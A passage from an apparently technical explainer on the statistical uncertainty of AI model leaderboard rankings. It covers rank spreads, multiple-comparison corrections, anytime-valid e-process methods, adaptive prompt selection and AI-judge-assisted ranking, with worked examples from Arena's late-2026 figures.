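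The next table applies both formulas to the top of the text leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The scores and the spreads in the last column come from Arena. The model names come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家.

| Model | Votes | Score | Interval | Spread from these figures | Spread on Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,273 | 1,526 ± 10 | 1,516 to 1,536 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
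| Gemini 4 Argon | 20,779 | 1,522 ± 5 | 1,517 to 1,527 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Muse Wonder | 12,696 | 1,511 ± 6 | 1,505 to 1,517 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15,793 | 1,507 ± 6 | 1,501 to 1,513 | 3 to 9 | 3 to 10 |

No model's interval lies entirely above Carbon's, so Carbon's best rank is 1. The intervals of two other models, Argon and Muse Wonder, extend above the lower end of Carbon's interval, 1,516, so Carbon's worst rank is 3.

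For the other three models, the calculated spread differs from Arena's by one place because of rounding. Arena rounds both the score and the margin, so an endpoint calculated from them can be off by as much as a point. Argon's lower end and Muse Wonder's upper end are both calculated as 1,517. Arena's spreads imply that Muse Wonder's is slightly higher before rounding, which makes third place possible for Argon. Spreads recalculated from the published figures can differ from Arena's in this way wherever two endpoints are nearly equal.

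The spreads also show how uncertain top-ten membership is. Twenty models had a best rank of 10 or better, but only five of them also had a worst rank in that range.

LMArena also wrote in its announcement that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap", but this rule counts too many pairs as tied. Muse Wonder's rank spread runs from first to eighth, and that of an Anthropic model with 1,494 points, plus or minus 4, runs from seventh to 21st. The spreads overlap at seventh and eighth, so the rule counts the two models as tied. But the Anthropic model's score interval ends at 1,498 and Muse Wonder's starts at 1,505, so Muse Wonder is ahead by Arena's intervals. The rank spreads overlap only because each model also has other rivals whose positions are uncertain.

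A list of rank intervals therefore loses some of the information the votes give about particular pairs. *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed a diagram that keeps this information. A line leads down from one model to another whenever the data settle their order, and models without a connecting path could come in either order. The diagram represents every complete ranking that remains possible, and none of these would place the Anthropic model above Muse Wonder.

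### A four-point lead

Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon gives it a win probability of 50.6%. Ignoring any covariance between the two scores, the margin of error for the gap is $\sqrt{10^2+5^2}=11.2$ points, so the 95% interval for Carbon's lead runs from about −7 to 15 points. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 4 points nearly half the time. IT之家 reasonably treated them as tied for first. The lead was 5 points on 18 November and 7 on 22 November, both well inside that interval.

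A direct comparison would need about 29,000 votes between the two models to reduce the margin of error to 4 points. Carbon had 4,273 votes against all its opponents combined. If Carbon's true lead were exactly 4 points, a test with 29,000 votes would detect it only half the time, because the measured lead is as likely to fall below 4 points as above. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 59,000 votes.

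### When every interval has to be right

The chance that 14 independent 95% intervals all contain their true values is about 49%. Arena's board had 422 models on 18 November, so about 21 of its 95% intervals should miss their true values.

This matters for ranks because each rank depends on all the intervals. The 2024 paper therefore said that ranks require simultaneous coverage, meaning a 95% chance that all the intervals contain their true scores at once. If they do, a model whose interval lies entirely above another's is better, and every rank spread contains the true rank.

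Klein, Wright and Wieczorek proved this for the same overlap rule in *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations* (2020), five years before LMArena adopted the rank spread. They wanted to show how uncertain the US Census Bureau's rankings of states are. In 2011, for example, workers in Alabama averaged 23.9 minutes getting to work, the 27th-shortest time among the states and Washington, D.C. Klein and colleagues widened all 51 intervals to give a 90% chance that every one contained the true average. Twenty intervals then lay entirely below Alabama's, 18 lay entirely above it, and 12 overlapped it. Alabama's rank could therefore be anywhere from 21 to 33.

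They widened the intervals with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of intervals. For 422 models and a total error of 5%, each interval extends 3.85 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, which makes it about twice as wide. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS used a much more conservative correction based on the chi-squared distribution, which gives intervals of 8.1 standard errors either way for only 50 models. LMSYS noted that this correction made the intervals looser, and reported both corrected and uncorrected ones.

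The intervals on the leaderboard appear to be uncorrected. LMArena's example for its Arena-Rank package uses ordinary 95% intervals, and LMArena said on releasing the package that the same code powered all its leaderboards. The published margins are also close to the coin formula's, whereas a Bonferroni correction would make Carbon's margin about 20 points instead of 10. Arena's rank spreads therefore lack the guarantee that the 2024 paper called for. That paper's simulation doesn't provide the guarantee either, because it checked how often uncorrected intervals contained the true scores, not how often the ranks were right.

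The overlap rule partly makes up for this, because it is stricter than a test of a single gap. If two equally good models have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals fail to overlap only 0.6% of the time. But the errors add up when many models are close. If 100 models were equally good, and so all tied for first, any one of them would have a best rank worse than 1 about 10% of the time, and at least one spread would be wrong 98% of the time. Arena's scores span several hundred points, so mistakes should be rarer there, but the coverage rate of its spreads is still unknown.

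### Testing differences instead of scores

The rank of a model depends only on which rivals have higher scores, so a statistician can test the gaps between scores directly. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, did this in two steps. They calculated intervals for the differences between one item and all the others, wide enough to be right together 95% of the time. Then they counted how many rivals were clearly better and how many were clearly worse. With $p$ items, the possible ranks run from

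$$1+\#\{\text{clearly better}\}\quad\text{to}\quad p-\#\{\text{clearly worse}\}.$$

One of their examples ranks five areas of the United States by how well children from poor families do later in life. Trenton came third. Linton was clearly better and Albany clearly worse, but Trenton's differences from Gordon and Jordan could have been chance, so its rank was between 2 and 4.

The size of the correction depends on how many ranks must be right at once. Ranking one model among 422 requires 421 differences to be right together, while ranking every model requires all 88,831 pairwise differences to be right. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for these methods, uses mathematics scores from the 2018 PISA school tests as an example. The United Kingdom came 13th among the developed countries, and the 95% interval for its rank alone ran from 7 to 23. When the intervals had to cover all the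 countries at once, Germany's ran from 7 to 24, while those of Mexico and Chile contained only two ranks each.

Mogstad and colleagues proved that when all standard errors are equal, their rank intervals are never wider than those of Klein and colleagues. In simulations with other settings, the Mogstad intervals were usually much narrower. The Census Bureau has since also studied a version based on differences, in *A Joint Confidence Region for a Ranking Based on Differences* (2024).

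Mogstad and colleagues showed that a simple bootstrap of the ranks fails when more than two items have nearly equal true values. This method ranks the models in every bootstrap refit and reports the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Suppose again that 100 models are equally good. Chance spreads their fitted scores apart, and resampling adds a second round of chance. Because every resample draws from the same votes, a model that was unlucky in those votes almost never ranks first, although it is truly tied for first.

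The new intervals changed the conclusions of some well-known rankings. It remained fairly clear which countries did best and worst in the PISA tests. But in a national ranking of US areas by children's later success, it was often impossible to tell whether an area ranked high or low. Ranks were more certain when only the 50 most populous areas were compared, partly because this required fewer comparisons.

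### Tukey's test and Holm's correction

Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, based their rank intervals on a test that the statistician John Tukey devised in 1953. Two items count as different if

$$\frac{|y_i-y_j|}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}>q,$$

where $y_i$ is an item's estimate and $\sigma_i$ its standard error. The threshold $q$ is the value that the largest of these ratios would exceed only 5% of the time if all the items were equal. For 422 models it is about 4.9, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

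When all the true values are equal, the resulting rank intervals are all correct exactly 95% of the time. Otherwise they are all correct more often, so they are wider than necessary. An earlier simulation-based method gave intervals that were too narrow, and the chance that all of them were correct could fall very low when the true values were close. After Al Mohamad and colleagues adjusted both methods to reach the intended rate in the worst case, the two gave similar results, but the earlier method became too hard to adjust beyond 30 to 50 items.

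Tukey's test in this form assumes independent errors, but the errors in scores from one Bradley–Terry fit are correlated. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They use the estimated covariances to simulate chance errors in the scores, and in each simulation they record the largest standardized error among the gaps between pairs of scores. The value that this largest error exceeds in 5% of simulations becomes the threshold for every pair. If a model's worst rank is then 10 or better, they certify it as belonging in the top ten. All the certificates are correct at once at least about 95% of the time, provided that the evaluator chose in advance when to run the analysis.

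Holm's correction, another common choice, sorts the tests from the strongest evidence to the weakest. With $m$ tests, the strongest result must have a p-value below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. Al Mohamad and colleagues avoided a similar stepwise version of Tukey's test because nobody had proved that it limits the chance of putting two items in the wrong order. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) addresses this problem by testing "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as separate hypotheses.

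They applied the method to 15 language models that had answered multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. Every model had only one possible rank when they treated each model's 570,000 answers as independent. When they instead treated the 57 subjects as the independent units, the intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth, although the average scores were identical. Counting related answers as separate evidence can therefore make rank intervals far too narrow, and the same can happen when one person casts many votes.

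Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest ignoring differences too small to matter. In one analysis, they required a lead of more than two percentage points in accuracy. A leaderboard reader might similarly ignore leads that give a win probability below 52%, which corresponds to 14 Elo points. Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon is well below that threshold. Its 19-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 exceeds the threshold by only 5 points, less than one standard error, so the votes aren't enough to show that this lead matters either.

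### Gemini 4 Carbon's rank under five rules

Carbon's rank interval depends heavily on the choice of rule. The table shows the interval under five rules, calculated from Arena's rounded mid-November figures with 422 models and errors assumed to be independent. Because of the rounding, the worst ranks under the last three rules could be off by a place or two.

| Rule | Carbon's possible ranks |
| --- | --- |
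| Test each gap separately, with no correction | 1 to 2 |
| Compare ordinary 95% intervals, as Arena does | 1 to 3 |
| Test the gaps, with a Bonferroni correction for Carbon's rank alone | 1 to 4 |
| Test the gaps, with Tukey's correction for all ranks | 1 to 8 |
| Compare intervals with a Bonferroni correction for all scores | 1 to 10 |

The uncorrected test separates Carbon from Muse Wonder because their 15-point gap is 2.5 standard errors. That is good evidence for someone who planned to compare only those two models, but weaker evidence for someone who searched the whole board for differences. Tukey's correction accounts for that search but leaves seven models that might be better than Carbon. A developer who wants to know where its own model ranks could use the third rule, but a leaderboard that publishes hundreds of ranks needs one of the last two to guarantee them all.

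### First place, or 29th

The text leaderboard has far more votes than most of Arena's other rankings. In one of its smaller categories, though, the leader had only 1,022 votes. Arena gave it 1,544 points, plus or minus 19, and a rank spread from 1 to 13. The runner-up was one point behind but had 2,867 votes and a narrower spread, from 1 to 9.

The leaderboard for mathematics prompts was even less certain. According to Sargent and colleagues, its top model in October 2026 could have had any rank from 1 to 29. The five highest-scoring models had an average of 27 possible ranks.

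On 22 November, Arena based this leaderboard on 726,401 votes for 410 models. Each model had about 3,500 battles on average, compared with 43,000 on the full text leaderboard, so a typical margin of error was about 3.5 times as wide. Under Arena's overlap rule, a new model with 1,000 votes would have to lead a rival with an average number of votes by about 33 points to be clearly ahead, which was the gap between first and fifteenth place.

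## 2026: valid conclusions from adaptively collected votes

A 95% confidence interval misses the true value 5% of the time if an analyst decides in advance how many votes to collect and calculates it once. Leaderboards don't meet these conditions, because scores change as votes arrive, readers check them whenever they like, and a developer can wait for a high score before announcing a result. In 2026, several research groups published methods that keep their error rates when people watch the results continuously, or when earlier votes decide which models are compared next.

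### Repeated looks

Suppose two models are equally good and an analyst tests the votes for a difference, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the analyst also looks at the halfway point and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to 8.3%. With ten evenly spaced looks, it is 19%. The statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated the size of this effect in 1969. An analyst who never stops looking is certain to find a "significant" difference, because the lead, measured in standard errors, fluctuates and eventually passes any fixed limit.

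Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured how repeated looks at the data affect rank intervals. They simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 test questions and calculated rank intervals with Holm's correction at an error rate of 5%. With a single planned look, at least one interval was wrong in 3.3% or 3.6% of runs, depending on the statistical test. With 200 looks, at least one was wrong at some point in 30% or 51% of runs.

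Repeated looks cause the most errors when models are exactly tied. When the six models included two tied pairs, the error rates at 200 looks were 9.7% and 18%. When no two models were exactly equal but some differed by only 0.4 percentage points, the rates were 4.6% and 11.7%. On Arena, the problem is therefore greatest at the top of the leaderboard, where models are nearly level.

Whether an interval keeps its coverage also depends on why the evaluator stops collecting votes. Zhou, Ye and colleagues warn in *CELEUS* that intervals can lose their 95% coverage when an evaluator keeps updating them until they reach a target width. Near an even match, though, the width depends almost entirely on the number of votes, so this rule hardly favours lucky results. Stopping once one model is clearly ahead is more harmful because it does favour them, and LMArena's May 2025 rule for ending a new model's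 extra battles early was of this kind.

### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

The new methods measure evidence with an imaginary gambler who bets on model A before each battle with B. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. A win for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the models are equally good, the average multiplier is

$$0.5\times1.2+0.5\times0.8=1,$$

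so the bet is fair, and if A is worse than B, the gambler loses money on average. A gambler who becomes rich is therefore evidence that A is better. In this example, the analyst declares A better once the gambler's wealth reaches 20.

The chance of a false declaration is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. To see why, suppose A is no better than B and the gambler stops on reaching 20. If the chance of ever getting there is $q$, the gambler's average final wealth is at least $20q$. No stopping rule can turn fair or unfavourable bets into an average profit, so $20q$ cannot exceed 1, and $q$ cannot exceed 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. In symbols, if $E_t$ is the wealth after $t$ votes and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error,

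$$P\!\left(E_t\ge\tfrac1\alpha\ \text{ for some } t\right)\le\alpha.$$

Statisticians call this kind of wealth an e-process. If the tested hypothesis (here, that A is no better than B) is true, the e-process averages at most 1 under every stopping rule. A conclusion based on it is anytime-valid, meaning that it remains valid even if the analyst checks after every vote and stops for any reason. LMSYS already listed e-values, the single-look version, among its tools in 2024, but Arena publishes ordinary intervals.

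If A really wins 60% of the time, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.6\ln1.2+0.4\ln0.8=0.0201$$

per vote. Reaching 20 requires a total of $\ln20=3.00$, which takes about 150 votes. The number varies a lot from run to run, and about one run in ten needs more than 300.

A test that allows looking at any time needs more votes than an ordinary test. Sixty wins in 100 votes are two standard errors from an even split, which is just enough for an ordinary test, but they leave the gambler with only 7.5 units. After 90 wins in 150 votes, the gambler has 20.5.

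The same idea gives intervals if the analyst runs a gambler against every possible win probability and keeps the values whose gambler has not yet become rich. The intervals over time form a confidence sequence, which means there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. In a common version based on the work of Herbert Robbins, each interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors either way, instead of 1.96. A margin of 10 Elo points would become about 15.

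### How much to stake

The gambler above stakes 20% of their wealth on each vote, which is the best stake when A wins 60% of the time. If A wins less than 55% of the time, this gambler goes broke in the long run, even when A is the better model. A 55% win probability corresponds to a lead of 35 points. Arena's top fifteen models in November 2026 spanned slightly less than that, so this gambler would lose money in the long run on every pair among them.

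The best stake is a fraction $2p-1$ of the gambler's wealth, where $p$ is the win probability. For a 4-point lead, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's over Gemini 4 Argon in mid-November, that is 1.15%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by 0.000066 per vote, and the wealth takes about 45,000 votes on average to reach 20. An ordinary test that allows for a lead in either direction would need about 59,000 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the same lead. A pair of gamblers, one betting on each model, would need a threshold of 40 to give the same protection, which would take about 56,000 votes.

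Nobody knows the win probability beforehand. The gambler can estimate it from earlier votes, because the guarantee holds for any stake chosen before the next vote. Another option is to divide the starting money among several gamblers with different stakes and add up their wealth. Khosravi and Huo used five stakes, from 3% to 50%. After 20,000 questions in a close race among six models, a single 25% stake had settled an average of 7.0 of the 15 pairs, while the five stakes together had settled 14.0. Even a 3% stake is too large for Carbon's lead, because without ties it loses money in the long run whenever the true lead is less than about 5 points.

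### Ranks that stay valid on benchmarks

Khosravi and Huo's remedy for repeated looks at the data is the rank confidence sequence, which gives each model a set of possible ranks. There is a 95% chance that every set contains its model's true rank at every look.

The method starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties. Three models have 13 such orderings and eight have 545,835. For each ordered pair, a gambler bets that one model outscores the other on the next question. The method rejects an ordering once the average wealth of the gamblers it contradicts reaches 20. For example, the ordering A, B, C contradicts the gamblers who bet on B over A, C over A and C over B. If they have 50, 8 and 5 units, their average is 21 and the method rejects the ordering. A model's possible ranks are the ones it holds in the remaining orderings.

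Although the method tests many orderings, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because only one ordering is true and the results can be wrong only if the method rejects that one. Averaging the wealth also avoids any assumption about how the models' scores are related. Scores on the same question usually are related, since a hard question tends to be hard for every model.

In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, this method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs. Khosravi and Huo also applied a faster version to the results of 395 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Halfway through the questions, it had determined the order of 86% of the pairs whose scores differed on the full test, and half of such pairs among the twenty best models. The evaluator may also stop testing a model once the question about that model is answered. Deciding which of the 395 models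 belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were clearly far below it.

The method in Kuang and Xia's *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) needed 41% to 47% fewer questions than rank confidence sequences to find the five best of 15 models. It tests each candidate top five directly and gives the most weight to the comparisons that seem to contradict it. Averaging would dilute strong evidence from a few pairs with weak evidence from the rest.

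Neither method works on battles, because both need scores on shared questions and each Arena prompt goes to only two models. Khosravi and Huo's method also needs a list of models that is fixed from the start and a question order that does not depend on the results. More fundamentally, a benchmark gives each model an average score, and averages always have an order. Battles give a win probability for each pair, and these can form a cycle, in which case none of the 13 orderings of three models is true.

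### SERPANT

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces SERPANT (Sequential E-value Ranking and Pruning via Adaptive Null Testing), a method for ranking models from battles. It runs a separate e-process for each direction of each pair. A "tournament-based" rule uses earlier results to choose the next battle, concentrating on the models that are hardest and most important to tell apart. The evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An extension finds the top $k$ models without ordering all of them.

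If models A and B are equally good, the next vote between them is a fair bet whatever earlier results led the site to pair them. SERPANT therefore remains valid under adaptive pairing and doesn't need the inverse-probability weights that a Bradley–Terry fit requires under unequal sampling.

Gu and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction to limit the chance of any false claim to 5%. With $M$ models there are $M(M-1)$ ordered pairs, so each gambler's wealth must reach $20M(M-1)$ instead of 20. For Arena's 427 models, the threshold is 3.6 million. Wealth grows exponentially, so the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. The table shows the average number of direct votes needed with the best stake.

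| Claims protected from error | Threshold | Votes if A wins 60% | Votes for a 4-point lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is better than B | 20 | 149 | 45,000 |
| Either model is better | 40 | 183 | 56,000 |
| Every pair among 10 models | 1,800 | 372 | 113,000 |
| Every pair among 427 models | 3.6 million | 750 | 228,000 |

Going from 10 models to 427 multiplies the number of pairs by about 2,000 but only doubles the votes needed for each pair, so a more sophisticated correction would save few votes. Khosravi and Huo tried the same Bonferroni rule on simulated benchmark scores. Their exact test settled about 7% more pairs than the Bonferroni rule after 500 questions and at most 3% more after 4,000.

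SERPANT needs more votes mainly because it tests each pair separately. In a Bradley–Terry fit, votes involving other models supply nearly all the information about the gap between two models. SERPANT's test of whether A beats B gains nothing from A's battles with C. If Arena's votes were spread evenly, at about 102 per pair, SERPANT would typically settle only gaps of about 205 points or more. It can concentrate votes on the pairs that matter, but all 9.2 million of Arena's votes would be enough to settle only about 40 gaps of 4 points. The benefit of testing pairs separately is that the conclusions about each pair don't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula.

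SERPANT combines pairs at one step, where it declares A better than C if it has declared A better than B and B better than C. According to Khosravi and Huo, this is the only step that requires preferences to be transitive. In a cycle, where C is also better than A, all three direct results could be correct, but combining them would put A above itself.

### When the bets are not fair

SERPANT also assumes that prompts are independent draws from one population. Suppose A wins 60% of battles against B on coding prompts and 40% on all others, and each kind makes up half of the total, so the two models are equally good overall. If a programming contest fills the site with coding prompts for a few days, the gambler who bets on A could reach 20 in about 150 votes. SERPANT would then declare A better, and that declaration would stand after the usual mix of prompts returned. Choosing a pair because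 of the prompt causes the same problem, since if a site sends mostly coding prompts to A and B, the votes mostly measure which is better at coding.

In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind in simulated benchmark tests. Methods that assume independent, identically distributed questions produced false winners both when each model was better on different questions and when scores within one long conversation depended on each other. They divide the benchmark into blocks, such as whole conversations, and set the stake on each block in proportion to its share of the questions. Scores within a block can then depend on each other in any way.

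Gao and colleagues run the same fixed benchmark repeatedly, so their method does not carry over directly to live votes. Blocks could still help with people who vote many times. A gambler could place one bet on all of a visitor's votes instead of one on each. Blocks would not help with a shift in the mix of prompts, which affects many visitors at once.

### Choosing prompts that separate the models

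Some prompts show the difference between two models better than others. If both models answer a simple factual question correctly, the vote is close to random. In November 2026, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues at Google Research published a method that chooses the prompts as well as the models.

They start with a pool of prompts and a target share $p(x)$ for each prompt $x$. The aim is to learn which model people prefer on average over those shares. At each step the method draws a prompt with a different probability, $q(x)$, which favours prompts likely to produce a clear preference. To keep the bet fair, it multiplies the gambler's wealth by an extra factor:

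$$E_t=E_{t-1}\times\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\times(1\pm f),$$

with a plus sign for a win and a minus sign for a loss. Here $f$ is the stake. The ratio $p/q$ is an inverse-probability weight, and on average it cancels the preference for certain prompts. If A is no better than B over the target shares, the average multiplier is therefore still at most 1.

Suppose the pool has two equally important prompts, and A wins 90% of votes on one and 60% on the other. A's overall win probability is 75%, and the best stake is 50%. The formula that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues derived gives the clearer prompt a 58% chance of being drawn. A win on that prompt multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.29, while a win on the less clear prompt multiplies it by 1.79. The gambler needs about 21 votes to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 23 when both prompts are equally likely to be drawn. The saving is small because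 the weights reduce the reward for winning on the prompt drawn more often. There would be no saving if people's preferences were the same on every prompt.

Nobody knows these win probabilities in advance, so a language model predicts them from the text of the prompts and the votes so far. The method mixes these predictions with ordinary sampling, so every prompt has some chance of being drawn. Bad predictions slow the method down but do not increase the chance of declaring the wrong winner, because only human votes count as wins and losses.

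The researchers tested prompt selection on three datasets of existing preferences, using Gemini 3.6 Flash for the predictions. The method needed fewer votes than random selection in 57% of trials on LMArena data, 57% on PPE (a second set of Arena votes), and 59% on UltraFeedback. These gains are modest, since random selection would score about 50% against itself, and the LMArena gain is only about one standard error. Choosing the prompts on which the model was most uncertain did much worse than random selection. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also choose questions to make an e-process grow faster, but they evaluate one model at a time on a fixed benchmark.

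### Sorting with uncertain comparisons

To rank all the models, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use quicksort and merge sort, standard sorting methods that don't compare most pairs directly. For each comparison the sorting method makes, it collects votes until one of the two gamblers reaches the threshold.

The method also accepts a higher chance of error for nearly equal models, because they take many votes to separate and putting them in the wrong order does little harm. Raising the accepted chance of error from 5% to 20%, for example, lowers the threshold from 20 to 5 and nearly halves the number of votes.

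The next table gives the results for quicksort. Agreement is the average share of votes that went to the higher-ranked model, and a random order would score 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Share of votes used | Agreement | Agreement of Bradley–Terry with all votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

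The paper bases its claim that the method needs only about 7% to 22% of the evaluation budget on these figures. The lowest figure comes from UltraFeedback, whose preferences derive from GPT-4's ratings. On human votes, the range is 10% to 22%. Much of the saving comes from sorting and early stopping. Quicksort with the same tolerance for every pair used 15.0%, 29.7% and 11.5% of the votes on the three datasets. The older active-ranking method by Heckel and colleagues used 52% to 73% and produced worse rankings.

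The table overstates the advantage of sorting over Bradley–Terry, because it gives the Bradley–Terry result only for the full set of votes, and that method also works with fewer. If 46 models were about equally good, 10,000 random votes would estimate the gap between any two of them with a standard error of about 23 points. A fairer test would fit the Bradley–Terry model to a random tenth of the votes and compare its ranking with the sorted one.

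The experiments also give a weaker guarantee for the whole ranking than the theory allows. If the tolerances for all possible pairs add up to 5%, there is a 95% chance that every comparison the sorting method makes is correct. But the experiments used a tolerance of 5% for each comparison. Merge sort can need up to 213 comparisons to rank 46 models, so about ten could be wrong on average. Extending the 95% guarantee to all 1,035 possible pairs would require a threshold of 20,700 and more than three times as many votes per comparison.

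Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found many cycles in the data. When preferences form a cycle, even error-free comparisons do not give a single correct ranking, and the final order depends on which pairs the sorting method compares. They therefore guarantee only that their ranking matches the one the same sorting method would produce from error-free comparisons.

The method suits a company that has its own collection of prompts and pays people to judge the answers. On Arena, visitors write the prompts, so the site can choose only which models answer them.

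### Correcting an AI judge with human votes

An AI judge can compare thousands of answers for the price of a few human votes, but its verdicts may differ from people's. Prediction-powered methods combine the judge's verdicts on many prompts with a smaller number of human votes, which are used to correct the judge's bias. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to Chatbot Arena votes and produced a set of possible ranks for each model that allows for disagreement between the judge and people. Like such methods usually do, it requires a sampling scheme that does not depend on earlier votes.

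In November 2026, Sargent and colleagues extended the approach to adaptive sampling with a method called PP-Rank. It is easiest to see how it works with one pair of models. Suppose an AI judge prefers A on 62% of a very large set of prompts without human votes. On another 1,000 prompts that people have also judged, it prefers A 61% of the time, and people prefer A 57% of the time. The combined estimate of A's win probability is

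$$\hat p=57\%+\lambda\,(62\%-61\%),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight given to the judge. With full weight, $\lambda=1$, the estimate is 58%. The judge's general bias towards A cancels out because it affects both of its percentages equally. What remains is information about the prompts. The judge liked A slightly less on the 1,000 prompts than on the large set, which suggests that these prompts were slightly unfavourable to A.

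A poor judge adds more noise than information if it gets full weight. PP-Rank therefore estimates the best weight for each pair from the data. The table shows how many human votes are needed with a judge to match the precision of 100 human votes without one. These counts apply when people and the judge each split about evenly between the two models and unrated prompts are unlimited.

| Judge agrees with a voter | Best weight | Votes needed with full weight | Votes needed with the best weight |
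| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of the time | 0.2 | 160 | 96 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 80 | 64 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

With the best weight, even a bad judge does no harm in large samples. But the savings are limited because people disagree. The two graduate students in the 2024 Chatbot Arena paper agreed on only 79% to 90% of battles, and an AI judge is unlikely to predict a single visitor's vote much better than that.

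To score all the models at once, PP-Rank makes the same correction inside a Bradley–Terry fit. For a pair $a$ and a result $y$, let $g_a(y)$ be the surprise in that result, given the current scores, which counts towards one model and against the other. The fitted scores solve

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a\lambda_a\,g_a\big(f_a(\tilde x_i)\big)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g_{a_t}(y_t)-\lambda_{a_t}\,g_{a_t}\big(f_{a_t}(x_t)\big)}{\pi_t(a_t)}=0.$$

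The first sum covers the judge's predictions $f_a$ for every pair of models on $N$ unrated prompts. The second covers the $T$ human votes $y_t$ and subtracts the judge's predictions for the same battles. Dividing by $\pi_t(a_t)$, the probability that the site chose that pair, corrects for adaptive sampling. The judge's contributions cancel on average, so the scores describe human preferences as they would be if every pair were equally common, even if the Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation.

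Because PP-Rank uses the recorded probabilities, the site can let the prompt influence which models it chooses without biasing their scores. For example, it could send more coding prompts to two of the models.

### Why some pairs must stay random

Adaptive sampling lets a site avoid expensive models or pairs that visitors dislike. Sargent and colleagues proved that an AI judge reduces how often the site has to draw such pairs at random, but an imperfect judge cannot reduce it to zero. The site can learn how far the judge is wrong about a pair only by collecting human votes on it.

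Suppose the chance of drawing one pair shrinks over time as $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the vote number. The pair has about 2,000 votes after a million total votes, and about 4,000 after four million. Quadrupling the total only doubles the pair's votes, so the error in its correction falls by 29%, while the usual confidence intervals assume it halves. The proof covers all "regular" estimators, roughly those that behave predictably when the true preferences change slightly. The share of random pairs could fall to zero only if the judge were perfect.

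The necessary share depends on how much of the voters' behaviour the judge fails to predict. In the example of a judge that agrees with voters 80% of the time, a pair could appear 36% less often without any loss of precision. PP-Rank learns the required amount of random sampling as votes arrive. In the paper's synthetic experiments, combining this with the judge's predictions cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision. Tests with real prompts, answers and judge scores also gave narrower intervals than human votes alone, but they leave out changes that would occur on a live site.

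Sargent and colleagues assume, for example, that rated and unrated prompts all come from the same fixed population. Unrated prompts from 2024 could bias the scores if visitors in 2026 ask about different things. The judge must also have been trained on other data, and the models must be run on the unrated prompts, which becomes expensive with hundreds of models.

PP-Rank accounts for adaptive pairing but not for repeated checks of the results. Its guarantee is approximate, requires large samples, and covers only one analysis, on a date chosen in advance. A site that recalculated the results every day and announced the first clear winner would again have too many false alarms. It could instead fix twelve dates a year and divide the 5% chance of error equally among them. An interval for a single score would then extend 2.87 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, making it 46% wider.

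## 2025 and 2026: whether one scale fits all prompts and voters

A single ranking assumes that one score per model can describe the votes of every kind of visitor on every kind of prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C, so a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A can occur only by chance. Real votes contain cycles, some because of noise and others only because the votes mix different prompts and people.

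### Looking for cycles in Arena's votes

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reported many cycles in the votes they used to test their sorting method. Daynauth and colleagues found that the Bradley–Terry ranking did not preserve the voters' order in nearly a quarter of the sets of three Arena models.

Much of that could be due to chance. The Arena data had about 153 votes per pair on average. If one model is really 20 Elo points better than another, the worse model will still win a majority of 153 votes about 24% of the time. SLAM, the smaller dataset, had only 52 votes per pair, and the ranking contradicted the voters' order more often there. Noise would produce such a difference, although SLAM also compared different models.

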